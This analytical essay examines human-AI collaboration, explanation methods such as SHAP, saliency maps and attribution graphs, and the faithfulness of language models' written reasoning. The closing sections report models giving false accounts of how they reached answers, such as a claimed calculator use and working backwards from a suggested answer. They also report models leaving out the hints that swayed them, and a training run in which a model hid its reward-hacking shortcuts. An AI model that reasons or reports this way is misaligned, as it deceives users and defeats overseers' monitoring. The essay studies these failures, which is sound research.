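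People working with a system did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the system, by 0.23. When people alone were better than the system, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the system alone was better, the combination did worse than the system, by 0.54.

Two tasks from one of these studies illustrate the pattern. When identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the system 73 per cent, and people using the system 90 per cent. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the system 73 per cent, and people using the system 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding whether to trust the system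 when its answer differs from theirs.

The results varied widely between experiments, and these averages leave much of that variation unexplained. About 85 per cent of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of answers. On tasks such as writing a text or making an image, people and systems together did slightly better than either alone, but the gain was not statistically significant.

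All these experiments are at least three years old. Systems have improved so much since then that they now outperform people at more tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in tasks where the system outperformed people.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

In the same analysis, explanations of the system's outputs made no significant difference. But such an average could combine two effects. An explanation might make people more likely to agree with any output, or might help them tell right outputs from wrong ones.

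Accuracy alone can't distinguish these effects. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80 per cent of the time, and people agree with 70 per cent of its right answers and 70 per cent of its wrong ones. They will be right 62 per cent of the time. If an explanation raises both rates of agreement to 90 per cent, they will be right 74 per cent of the time. The explanation will seem to have helped, but people will be no better at recognising errors and will make more mistakes when the system is wrong.

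To tell the effects apart, researchers have to report results for right and wrong outputs separately. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) does this in an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 difficult cases from a short description and one or more images. One group had no help. The others saw advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

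The group with step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group with no help and 7.2 points higher than the group with the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors.

The figures for wrong diagnoses only partly support this. Radiologists who saw the list followed a wrong first suggestion at least 63 per cent of the time. Those who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30 per cent of the time, and those who saw the plain diagnosis did so 25 to 31 per cent of the time. So the reasoning was much safer than the list, but no safer than the plain diagnosis, which came with almost no explanation. These percentages also come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format.

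The quality of the advice also differed, because GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it gave a plain diagnosis. Radiologists shown the reasoning still did better in a regression that accounted for the model's errors. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage. That comparison leaves out many of the cases in which advice could have made a difference, so it doesn't rule out a benefit. The model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

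Earlier studies mostly tested explanations that list the features that most influenced the system's output. Buijsman finds that these lists did little or nothing to improve people's decisions. They also didn't help people predict what the system would do with a new input, so Buijsman thinks they failed to make the systems understandable. If that is right, we can learn little from these studies about what a good explanation could achieve.

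Buijsman is more encouraged by explanations that make an output easier to check. In some studies, people relied less on wrong outputs when researchers tailored explanations to the task for this purpose. In a study by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, even after it began to make more mistakes.

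### Evidence instead of a verdict

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed a different kind of help, which he calls evaluative AI. The user chooses a hypothesis and the system shows the evidence for and against it, but need not recommend an answer. A doctor could look at the evidence for and against pneumonia, then do the same for heart failure. Miller hopes this will keep people from fixating on a machine's recommendation and leave them in control of the decision.

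Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this idea using the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. A user can also discount a feature; in the paper's example, a doctor looking at a skin lesion ignores dense hair even though the system gives it a large weight.

In one experiment, 302 people recruited online judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high, given six features such as age, location and quality of construction. One group saw a machine-learning system's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction. The third saw the evidence for and against each price level, also without the prediction. Unknown to the participants, the system was wrong about half of the houses.

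| What people saw | Agreed with a wrong prediction | Disagreed with a right prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Its evidence only | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% |

People who saw the evidence on all three prices took about as long as the others and did best on a score that rewards being confident when right and unsure when wrong. Compared with people who saw the system's prediction, they were much less likely to make the same mistakes as the system and only slightly more likely to reject its correct answers.

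However, this advantage depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose that people behave as in the table, and that they always choose the right price when they reject a wrong prediction. If the system is right half the time, people who see evidence on all three prices will be right about 61 per cent of the time, and people who see the prediction about 54 per cent. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, the figures become 73 and 77 per cent, so the prediction is more useful. People might behave differently with a better system.

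Evidence can also mislead. For one house, the weights favoured a medium price although the true price was high, and in a follow-up experiment everyone who saw the weights chose medium. The simple model behind the display also treats the features as independent. If newer houses tend to be better built, a user who adds the weights for age and quality will partly count the same advantage twice, which is a form of the radiologists' mistake.

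### From lay participants to professionals

Experiments with lay participants are good for comparing displays because researchers can recruit hundreds of people, assign them at random and control how often the system is wrong. But someone guessing house prices has little evidence of her own and little at stake. A doctor may know things the system doesn't, and has habits and responsibilities that can make her more cautious or more stubborn. Le and colleagues note that in two earlier studies, radiologists who formed their own view first were less likely to use AI advice, even when the AI was more accurate.

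Some findings from lay participants also hold for experts. When lay participants used AI to help judge whether people in photographs were over 21, those who were less accurate gained more from it. Among equally accurate participants, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found the same pattern among the 227 radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

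Martin found the same pattern among the radiologists. With AI, their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.52 percentage points across all 15 findings with predictions. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy one standard deviation better gained about 0.49 points more. This association doesn't show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them, and it was no longer statistically significant when Martin used a more detailed measure of how well confidence matched accuracy.

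Simulations with professionals can differ from ordinary practice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, a chatbot provided an assessment before the consultation. If physicians had been copying the assessments, their notes should have differed from those of physicians who received none. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the physicians checked the assessments carefully or never read them.

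## Can explanation methods show what an output rests on?

A physician can check an assessment most directly if she knows what it rests on. Suppose the X-ray system returns a positive output for a patient whose film looked clear to her, and an explanation method highlights an area behind the heart. She looks again and finds a shadow she had missed. She can now see the evidence of pneumonia herself, whereas the output alone indicated only that the film contained some.

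### From higher-order to first-order evidence

An explanation can show what an output rests on only if it is faithful. The output does not rest on a highlighted area that played no part in the calculation. The explanation must also name something the doctor can recognise, such as a shadow rather than a texture nobody can see. It must show how the inputs combine, so that she can tell what would happen to the output if one of them were wrong. And she must be able to judge whether the inputs bear on the claim, as her knowledge of lungs lets her do for a shadow.

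When an explanation meets all these conditions, the output may provide no further evidence. For example, the earlier system gives a positive output for any shadow, dense or faint. A doctor who had only that output put the probability of pneumonia at 0.50. If she then finds that the shadow is dense, which has a likelihood ratio of 29, she should raise the probability to 0.76. If it is faint, she should lower it to 0.31. In both cases she should use the shadow's likelihood ratio instead of the output's, because the output indicated only that there was a shadow.

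In other cases, the output still adds evidence beyond what the doctor can see. The system may measure the density of a shadow more precisely than she can, or also respond to a texture that is invisible to her. She then sees part of the evidence herself, but for the rest she still depends on how often the system has been right about films with a similar shadow.

An unfaithful explanation can still lead a doctor to real evidence. Suppose a system that detects pneumonia in chest scans responded only to a scanner mark, but the explanation method mistakenly highlighted the area behind the heart. If the doctor finds a shadow there, it is as good a sign of pneumonia as any other such shadow. But she will be wrong about what the system responded to, and she may rely on it to find such shadows in other patients.

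### Dividing an output among its inputs

The most widely used explanation methods are feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to an output. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced one of the best known, SHAP, in 2017. It is based on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members.

The calculation compares the patient with a baseline, for example a person with no symptoms. Imagine changing the inputs from the baseline's values to the patient's, one at a time and in a random order. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment when that input changes:

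φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the output when the inputs in the set S have the patient's values and the others have the baseline's. The sum covers every set S that leaves out input i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S change before i does. The number of possible sets doubles with every added input, and a system with 20 inputs has more than a million. Programs therefore normally estimate the values from a sample. SHAP also usually averages over many baseline cases from the training data instead of using one.

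With two inputs there are only two orders. Suppose a system reports pneumonia (1) or no pneumonia (0) from a shadow and a fever, the patient has both, and the baseline has neither. The formula becomes

φ_shadow = ½ · [v(shadow) − v(neither)] + ½ · [v(both) − v(fever)]

The system might require both signs (an AND rule), or it might require only one (an OR rule):

| Signs present | Output under AND | Output under OR |
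|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Shadow only | 0 | 1 |
| Fever only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under AND, the shadow's value is ½ · 0 + ½ · 1, or 0.5. Under OR, it is ½ · 1 + ½ · 0, which is also 0.5. The fever gets 0.5 under both rules too, so the two systems have identical explanations for this patient.

Now the doctor learns that the thermometer was faulty and the patient may have no fever. She should drop the conclusion if the system uses the AND rule, because the shadow alone would not have produced it, but keep it if the system uses the OR rule. She can't tell which to do from the Shapley values, because they leave out how the inputs combine.

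In this small case, she could get the missing information by running the system again without the fever. A program could also report an interaction score, v(both) − v(shadow) − v(fever) + v(neither), which is 1 under AND and −1 under OR. This partly gives the account Baum and colleagues wanted for Herbert of how the system's reasons affect one another. But 20 inputs would require 190 such scores, one for each pair, and three or more inputs can interact in ways that scores for pairs don't show.

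The scores also depend on the baseline. If the doctor compared her patient with someone who also had a shadow and a fever, every score would be zero, even though the output under the AND rule still depends on both.

### Does the explanation depend on the system?

For images, an attribution method usually produces a saliency map, in which the colour of each pixel shows its score. A map that highlights the lung might look convincing whatever the system had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and computed the map again. In the other, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network has learned no general connection between images and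 labels, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

Maps made from plain gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each pixel, passed both tests, as did GradCAM. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for and against the label, but a person could still make out the bird from the original picture in the map. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network, produces pictures much like some of these maps.

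However, whether a method passes the randomisation test can depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with specially made images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation now passed. Passing is also a low standard, because a method can pass without explaining anything. For example, a method that used the weights only to pick an arbitrary patch of the film would produce a new map whenever the weights changed.

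*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the worry to most other ways of examining a network. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance. The paper describes a similar exercise with a language network whose weights were all random. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, presumably because the activity carried traces of the words. So being able to read a concept from a network's activity does not show that the network uses it. The paper recommends, at a minimum, also running every analysis on a randomised copy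 of the network.

### What a score leaves open

Even a score that does depend on the system may not answer the doctor's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at answering questions about how a small change in one input would affect the output. These questions include whether the output would rise or fall, and whether it would change at all. Whether a system uses a scanner mark is a question of this kind.

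The methods in this family are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output for the baseline cases. A method is linear if each input gets the score it would get on its own whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input.

The problem arises even with one input. Suppose two systems estimate the probability of pneumonia from temperature alone. Both return 0.6 for a patient at 38.5 °C and average 0.4 for the baseline patients. A complete method must give temperature a score of 0.2 in both systems, because that is the difference between the two figures. Yet between 38.5 and 39 °C, one system's output might rise while the other's falls. The score reflects the difference between the patient's output and the baseline average, but the doctor wants to know how the output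 changes near the patient's own temperature.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any score and any two ways the output might behave near the patient's value. If a user guesses from the scores which of the two behaviours a system has, the guaranteed success rates for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, whatever rule the user follows. Tossing a coin reaches the same total, since it guarantees 0.5 for each. The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously, that the baseline includes cases outside the small range in question, and that the system might be any of a rich class of functions. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition. The result does not apply if the user knows that the system is linear.

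The theorem concerns guarantees, which have to cover every function in the class, so scores might still be informative about the systems people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They determined the right answers by varying one feature at a time and recording the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

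Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the system many times with altered inputs. They calculate that if a watermark might appear in ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of the systems that are sensitive to it, without falsely flagging any others, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. This approach can also distinguish a system that computes AND from one that computes OR. But someone has to think of the watermark first. Also, a film with its corner erased may be unlike any film in the training data, so the system's output for it may not reflect how the system treats ordinary films.

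### Rankings that change with retraining

People often use attribution scores to rank inputs by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is stable if it stays the same when developers retrain the system from different random numbers, and complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order.

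The shadow-and-mark system illustrates the proof. Depending on the starting values, training gives either the shadow or the mark the larger weight, and the two resulting systems fit the 200 films equally well. A faithful ranking is unstable because it must reverse between the two systems, while a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. Declaring a tie avoids both problems but makes the ranking incomplete.

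Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They propose training at least 25 versions of a system, averaging the scores, and reporting ties where the average can't separate two inputs. This suits someone who wants to know which inputs are informative in the data. But the doctor has an output from one particular system, and the average might show a tie between shadow and mark even if her system relies on the mark alone. A ranking that is right about her system is more useful to her, even if it is unstable.

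### Tracing an answer through a language model

Attribution methods relate inputs to outputs and mostly skip the steps in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those steps. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something people can name, and circuits, which are the parts of a network through which features affect one another and the output. An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects for a single input.

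Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single units in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a "replacement model" to imitate most of the network's calculations with 30 million artificial features, few of which are active at once. They labelled each feature by reading the passages of text that activated it. "Error nodes" in the graph represent the parts of the original's calculations that the replacement fails to reproduce. The method also copies the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without explaining them. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the technique in detail.

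In one case, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". The graph contained both a two-step route to this answer and a direct one. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The direct route linked "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" without going through Texas.

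Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues also intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step affected the answer.

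A user who had this explanation could treat what the output rests on as first-order evidence. She could recognise the steps, see how they combine, and check in an atlas that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the state's capital. She would then no longer need to rely on the model, but she could also have looked up the capital without it. An explanation this good would be worth much more for a question she couldn't settle with an atlas, though she might also find the steps harder to judge.

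Most outputs are still far from this standard. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those examples, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model did, and the researchers simplified them by hand, deciding which features belonged together. The estimate is rough, dates from early 2025, and concerns a model much weaker than current ones.

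Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) gave outside researchers a way to produce such graphs for several models whose weights anyone can download. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) counts 11 papers on explainability at one annual workshop on trustworthy language technology in 2026, up from 2 the year before, and attributes the rise to methods that examine models' internals. But the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the human labour involved as the field's most pressing problem, because large models have far more features than people can inspect.

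*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) proposes that language models label the features instead. This would save a lot of work, but each label would be the output of another trained system. A doctor who reads "inflammation" beside a feature would need a reason to think the labelling model was right.

### Many explanations of one network

A circuit that reproduces what a network does may not be the way the network does it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether finding such a circuit reveals how the network works, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network computed XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler rules in several ways. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could look separately for "only the first" and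 "only the second".

Researchers found 85 different circuits within a single network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of simpler rules, for a total of more than 45,000 candidate explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. The researchers also took two ways of building XOR and looked for places in the network whose activity matched the intermediate steps. Both ways passed the standard test, which involves altering a step and checking that the network's output changes as predicted, and together they fitted the network in 159 different places.

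The median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Networks that had to learn several rules at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues grant that these results might not hold for large language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear there should show why. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

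Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the reply that an explanation only has to help people predict and control a network, and that several can do so equally well. Whether this is enough depends on what the user wants to know. All 85 circuits return the right answer for every combination of inputs, so a doctor who only wanted to know what would happen if an input had been mismeasured could use any of them. But to treat an intermediate step as evidence, as with Texas, she has to know that the network took that step.

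In larger networks, even agreement about outputs is uncertain, because researchers can test only some of the possible inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that explanations fitting the tested cases equally well may differ on new ones. Redundancy can also mislead researchers. If either of two routes is enough to produce an output, disabling one changes nothing, just as removing the fever changes nothing under the OR rule. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the disabled route played no part. To avoid this mistake, she would have to disable the routes together as well as separately, and she may not know where the second one is.

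### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and use models that are interpretable from the start. Her central argument, which Páez quotes in *Axe the X in XAI*, begins "Explanations must be wrong." She reasons that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be equal to that model, and nobody would need the original.

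A readable model would solve the problem with the faulty thermometer. Suppose a scoring rule gives one point for a shadow and one for a fever. The doctor can see whether the rule reports pneumonia at two points, which requires both signs, or at one point, for which either sign is enough. She doesn't need a separate explanation that might be unfaithful.

Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that are simplified copies of a whole model, since a simpler copy has to differ from the original somewhere. It is weaker against statements about a single output. For example, "The score would have been the same without the scanner mark" can be exactly true, even though it is an incomplete account of the model and could not replace it.

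Readable models also have to be accurate enough, and their inputs have to mean something to the reader. The scoring rule applies only after someone has found a shadow. If a neural network finds the shadow, the doctor can read the rule but not how the network found the shadow, which is the most important step. A formula that added up the brightness of a million pixels would be simple, but it would contain nothing the doctor could recognise.

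### False assurance

Other critics worry more about how explanations affect their readers. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam wrote that current explanation methods offer "false hope" in health care. Boris Babic and colleagues warned the same year that explaining a black box after the fact gives people only a substitute for understanding.

A saliency map of a chest X-ray marks which region mattered to the system's output, but not what about that region mattered. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia in the lower right lung may see that area highlighted and assume the system responded to the shadow there. The map would look the same if the system had responded to the edge of a rib, so she would be treating her own guess as confirmation. According to Sullivan, Rudin makes the related point that a saliency map can be the same for several different labels.

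*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with more than 40 contributors, including Ghassemi, turns the complaint into a dilemma. Explanation after the fact typically uses a second, simpler model to account for the original. If people knew that the simpler model was completely faithful, the original would no longer be a black box. Any such explanation of a black box is therefore either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts verify a system's outputs.

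An explanation can be partly faithful, which the dilemma seems to overlook. By swapping Texas for California, Lindsey and colleagues got good evidence that one part of their graph was faithful, though they did not know that all of it was. That part could be enough for a user asking only about the Texas step. Nobody has done a comparable experiment for most saliency maps, so the charge that those maps give false assurance is hard to answer.

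### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts that post-hoc explanations are only approximate but notes that scientific models are too. Physicists learn a great deal from models that leave out friction. Oh argues that a partial explanation can contribute to knowledge if people state its limits and test what it suggests. Oh also observes that human experts' explanations suffer from confirmation bias, and that nobody proposes to stop using those explanations.

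Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise the disease in images of pancreas tissue. Researchers have traditionally concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin, but the explanation methods showed that the best network relied more on two other kinds of cell and on nerve tissue. The methods also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distances between islets and fat cells and found that they were significantly shorter in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass.

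This is a good case for using explanations in research, but the evidence comes mostly from the measurements. Even if the explanation had been unfaithful and the network had used something else, the islets would still have been closer to the fat cells. The explanation suggested where to look, and the researchers then gathered first-order evidence that didn't depend on the network, like the doctor who finds a real shadow behind the heart. Answering her question about how much weight the output itself deserves would require a faithful explanation, and Oh leaves open how to measure whether an approximation is close enough.

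### The link between model and world

Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, thinks the debate focuses too much on the inside of models. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, she restates her 2022 claim that how much people can understand about the world from a model depends mainly on "link uncertainty", a lack of independent evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

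She compares two networks that are about equally opaque. One distinguishes melanomas from healthy moles in photographs, and the other tries to identify people's sexual orientation from their faces. Doctors already have strong evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the melanoma network can add to what they understand. The makers of the other network wanted it to support a theory about the hormonal origins of sexual orientation, but scientists dispute the supposed connection between facial structure and orientation. Opacity therefore can't explain the difference between the two cases.

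Sullivan's comparison bears on whether a user can judge if the feature an explanation names is relevant. Even a perfectly faithful report that the second network relied on jaw shape would not help a user who had no evidence that jaw shape is related to what the network predicts. She might get that evidence from more research on faces, but not from more research on the network.

Sullivan argues that the same example also illustrates an internal problem. The researchers' saliency maps showed that the network placed a lot of weight on make-up and hairstyle. Its accuracy was therefore much weaker evidence about facial structure than it had seemed, and nobody could have learned this from independent research on faces. Sullivan argues that the standard of proof for both the external link and the faithfulness of the explanation should rise with the harm a mistake would do.

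Dermatologists' knowledge of moles supports the melanoma network's output only if the network responds to the mole, and not to a ruler that someone placed beside the suspicious ones before photographing them.

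## Can a language model's written reasoning be taken as its reasons?

A saliency map can highlight a mole without showing whether the network responded to the mole's colour or its border. A language model that accepts images might write that the border is irregular, that irregular borders are more common in melanomas than in healthy moles, and that this mole is therefore suspicious. A dermatologist can check the first claim against the photograph and the second against what she knows about melanomas.

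### Writing before answering

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The program adds each new token to the input and runs the network again to get the next one. If the model writes "23 × 7 = 161" on the way to an answer, the 161 becomes part of the input for every later token, much like a number on scrap paper.

A chain of thought is working that a language model writes out before it answers. Models solve many problems better when they write one. "Reasoning models" write a long chain of thought, usually called the thinking, and then a shorter answer for the user. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a reward. The reward typically depends on whether the answer is right.

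Written reasoning can make a language model seem much less opaque, but the network that produces it is as opaque as before. Nobody can read a diagnosis off millions of weights, whereas a doctor can read "the crackles and the shadow suggest pneumonia, and the normal temperature means little because the patient took paracetamol" and weigh each claim as she would a colleague's. The remark about paracetamol is still an output of the network, just as the diagnosis is.

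### An argument and a report

The doctor can treat the text as an argument and ask whether its premises are true and support the diagnosis. The answer doesn't depend on who wrote the text or why. She can also treat the text as a report of what produced the diagnosis, and that report can be false even if the argument is good.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating the steps people take when they think through a problem is itself reasoning, because it can produce new information. Even if this is correct, a model's written reasoning may not have determined its answer, just as a person can write a good case for a decision she has already made for other reasons.

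Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated that the sum was near 92. Another determined that the sum ended in 5, since one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is a correct argument for the answer, and anyone who can add can use it to confirm the sum, but it is a false account of how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process.

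That explanation came after the answer, so it could not have produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also traced reasoning that the model wrote before answering. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it worked from the square root of 64, as the text suggested. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it did not have one. The graph showed no sign of any calculation, although the method could have missed it.

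In another version of the cosine problem, the prompt said that a person had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the model gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, its working changed to reach that answer. In the square-root problem, the model found the right root whatever answer they suggested. A reader with a calculator could find that the cosine is about 0.755 (in radians), but could not tell from the text where the 0.8 had come from.

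### Planted hints

Tracing how a model computed a single answer takes a lot of work, so most researchers test written reasoning by comparing the model's responses to different prompts. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

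Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They gave models hints, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured, and found that the hints swayed the models without being mentioned in their written reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six types of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the length of a model's written reasoning is not evidence that it discloses what influenced the answer.

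Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the thinking acknowledged them in 69.7 per cent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size.

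It also depended on the hint and on how the texts were judged. Young's main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. A second method searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor believes" and passed the remaining texts to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
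| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is probably large for the professor hint because the second method counted any mention of the professor, while the main judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A text can mention the professor and then continue as though his opinion made no difference. Young reported a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure, and attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a looser standard of acknowledgement. These percentages are therefore better for comparing hints and models within one study than for measuring how honest a model's reasoning is in general.

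A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of 12 such models. In 55.4 per cent of cases, the hint was acknowledged in the thinking but not in the answer, and in another 11.8 per cent it was acknowledged in neither. A referral letter that says "probably pneumonia" is a hint much like the professor's opinion, and a doctor shouldn't assume it had no effect because the model's answer doesn't mention it.

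*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a colleague's remark makes a radiologist look at a film again, and she notices a shadow. If she says she changed her mind because of the shadow, her explanation is true but leaves out the remark. Some of the models' texts may also be incomplete rather than false. The test may also count some switches that the hint didn't cause, since a model undecided between two options can change its answer when the prompt changes in any way. But neither point makes the text a complete report. If the doctor later learns that the letter's author had confused two patients, she will want to know whether the letter affected the answer.

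### When training affects the text

Developers can unintentionally make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes such an accident in one training run at Google, where a penalty meant to discourage reward hacks was applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a model its reward without properly doing the task.

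According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, language about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the thinking, the amount of language about shortcuts stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

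If training penalises written reasoning that mentions shortcuts, a model can lower the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Leaving them out of the text keeps whatever reward the shortcuts earn, so the training objective does not favour giving them up.

Training makes a text that mentions no shortcut weaker evidence that the model took none. Suppose that half of a model's solutions involve a shortcut, and that the text never mentions one when there is none. At the start of the run, a text with no mention of a shortcut is about 9 times as likely if the model took none as if it took one (1 / 0.112), so the chance of a shortcut is 10 per cent. By the end, the ratio is only 2.7 and the chance is 27 per cent. A reader who doesn't know about the training will go on treating such a text as the stronger evidence it was at the start.

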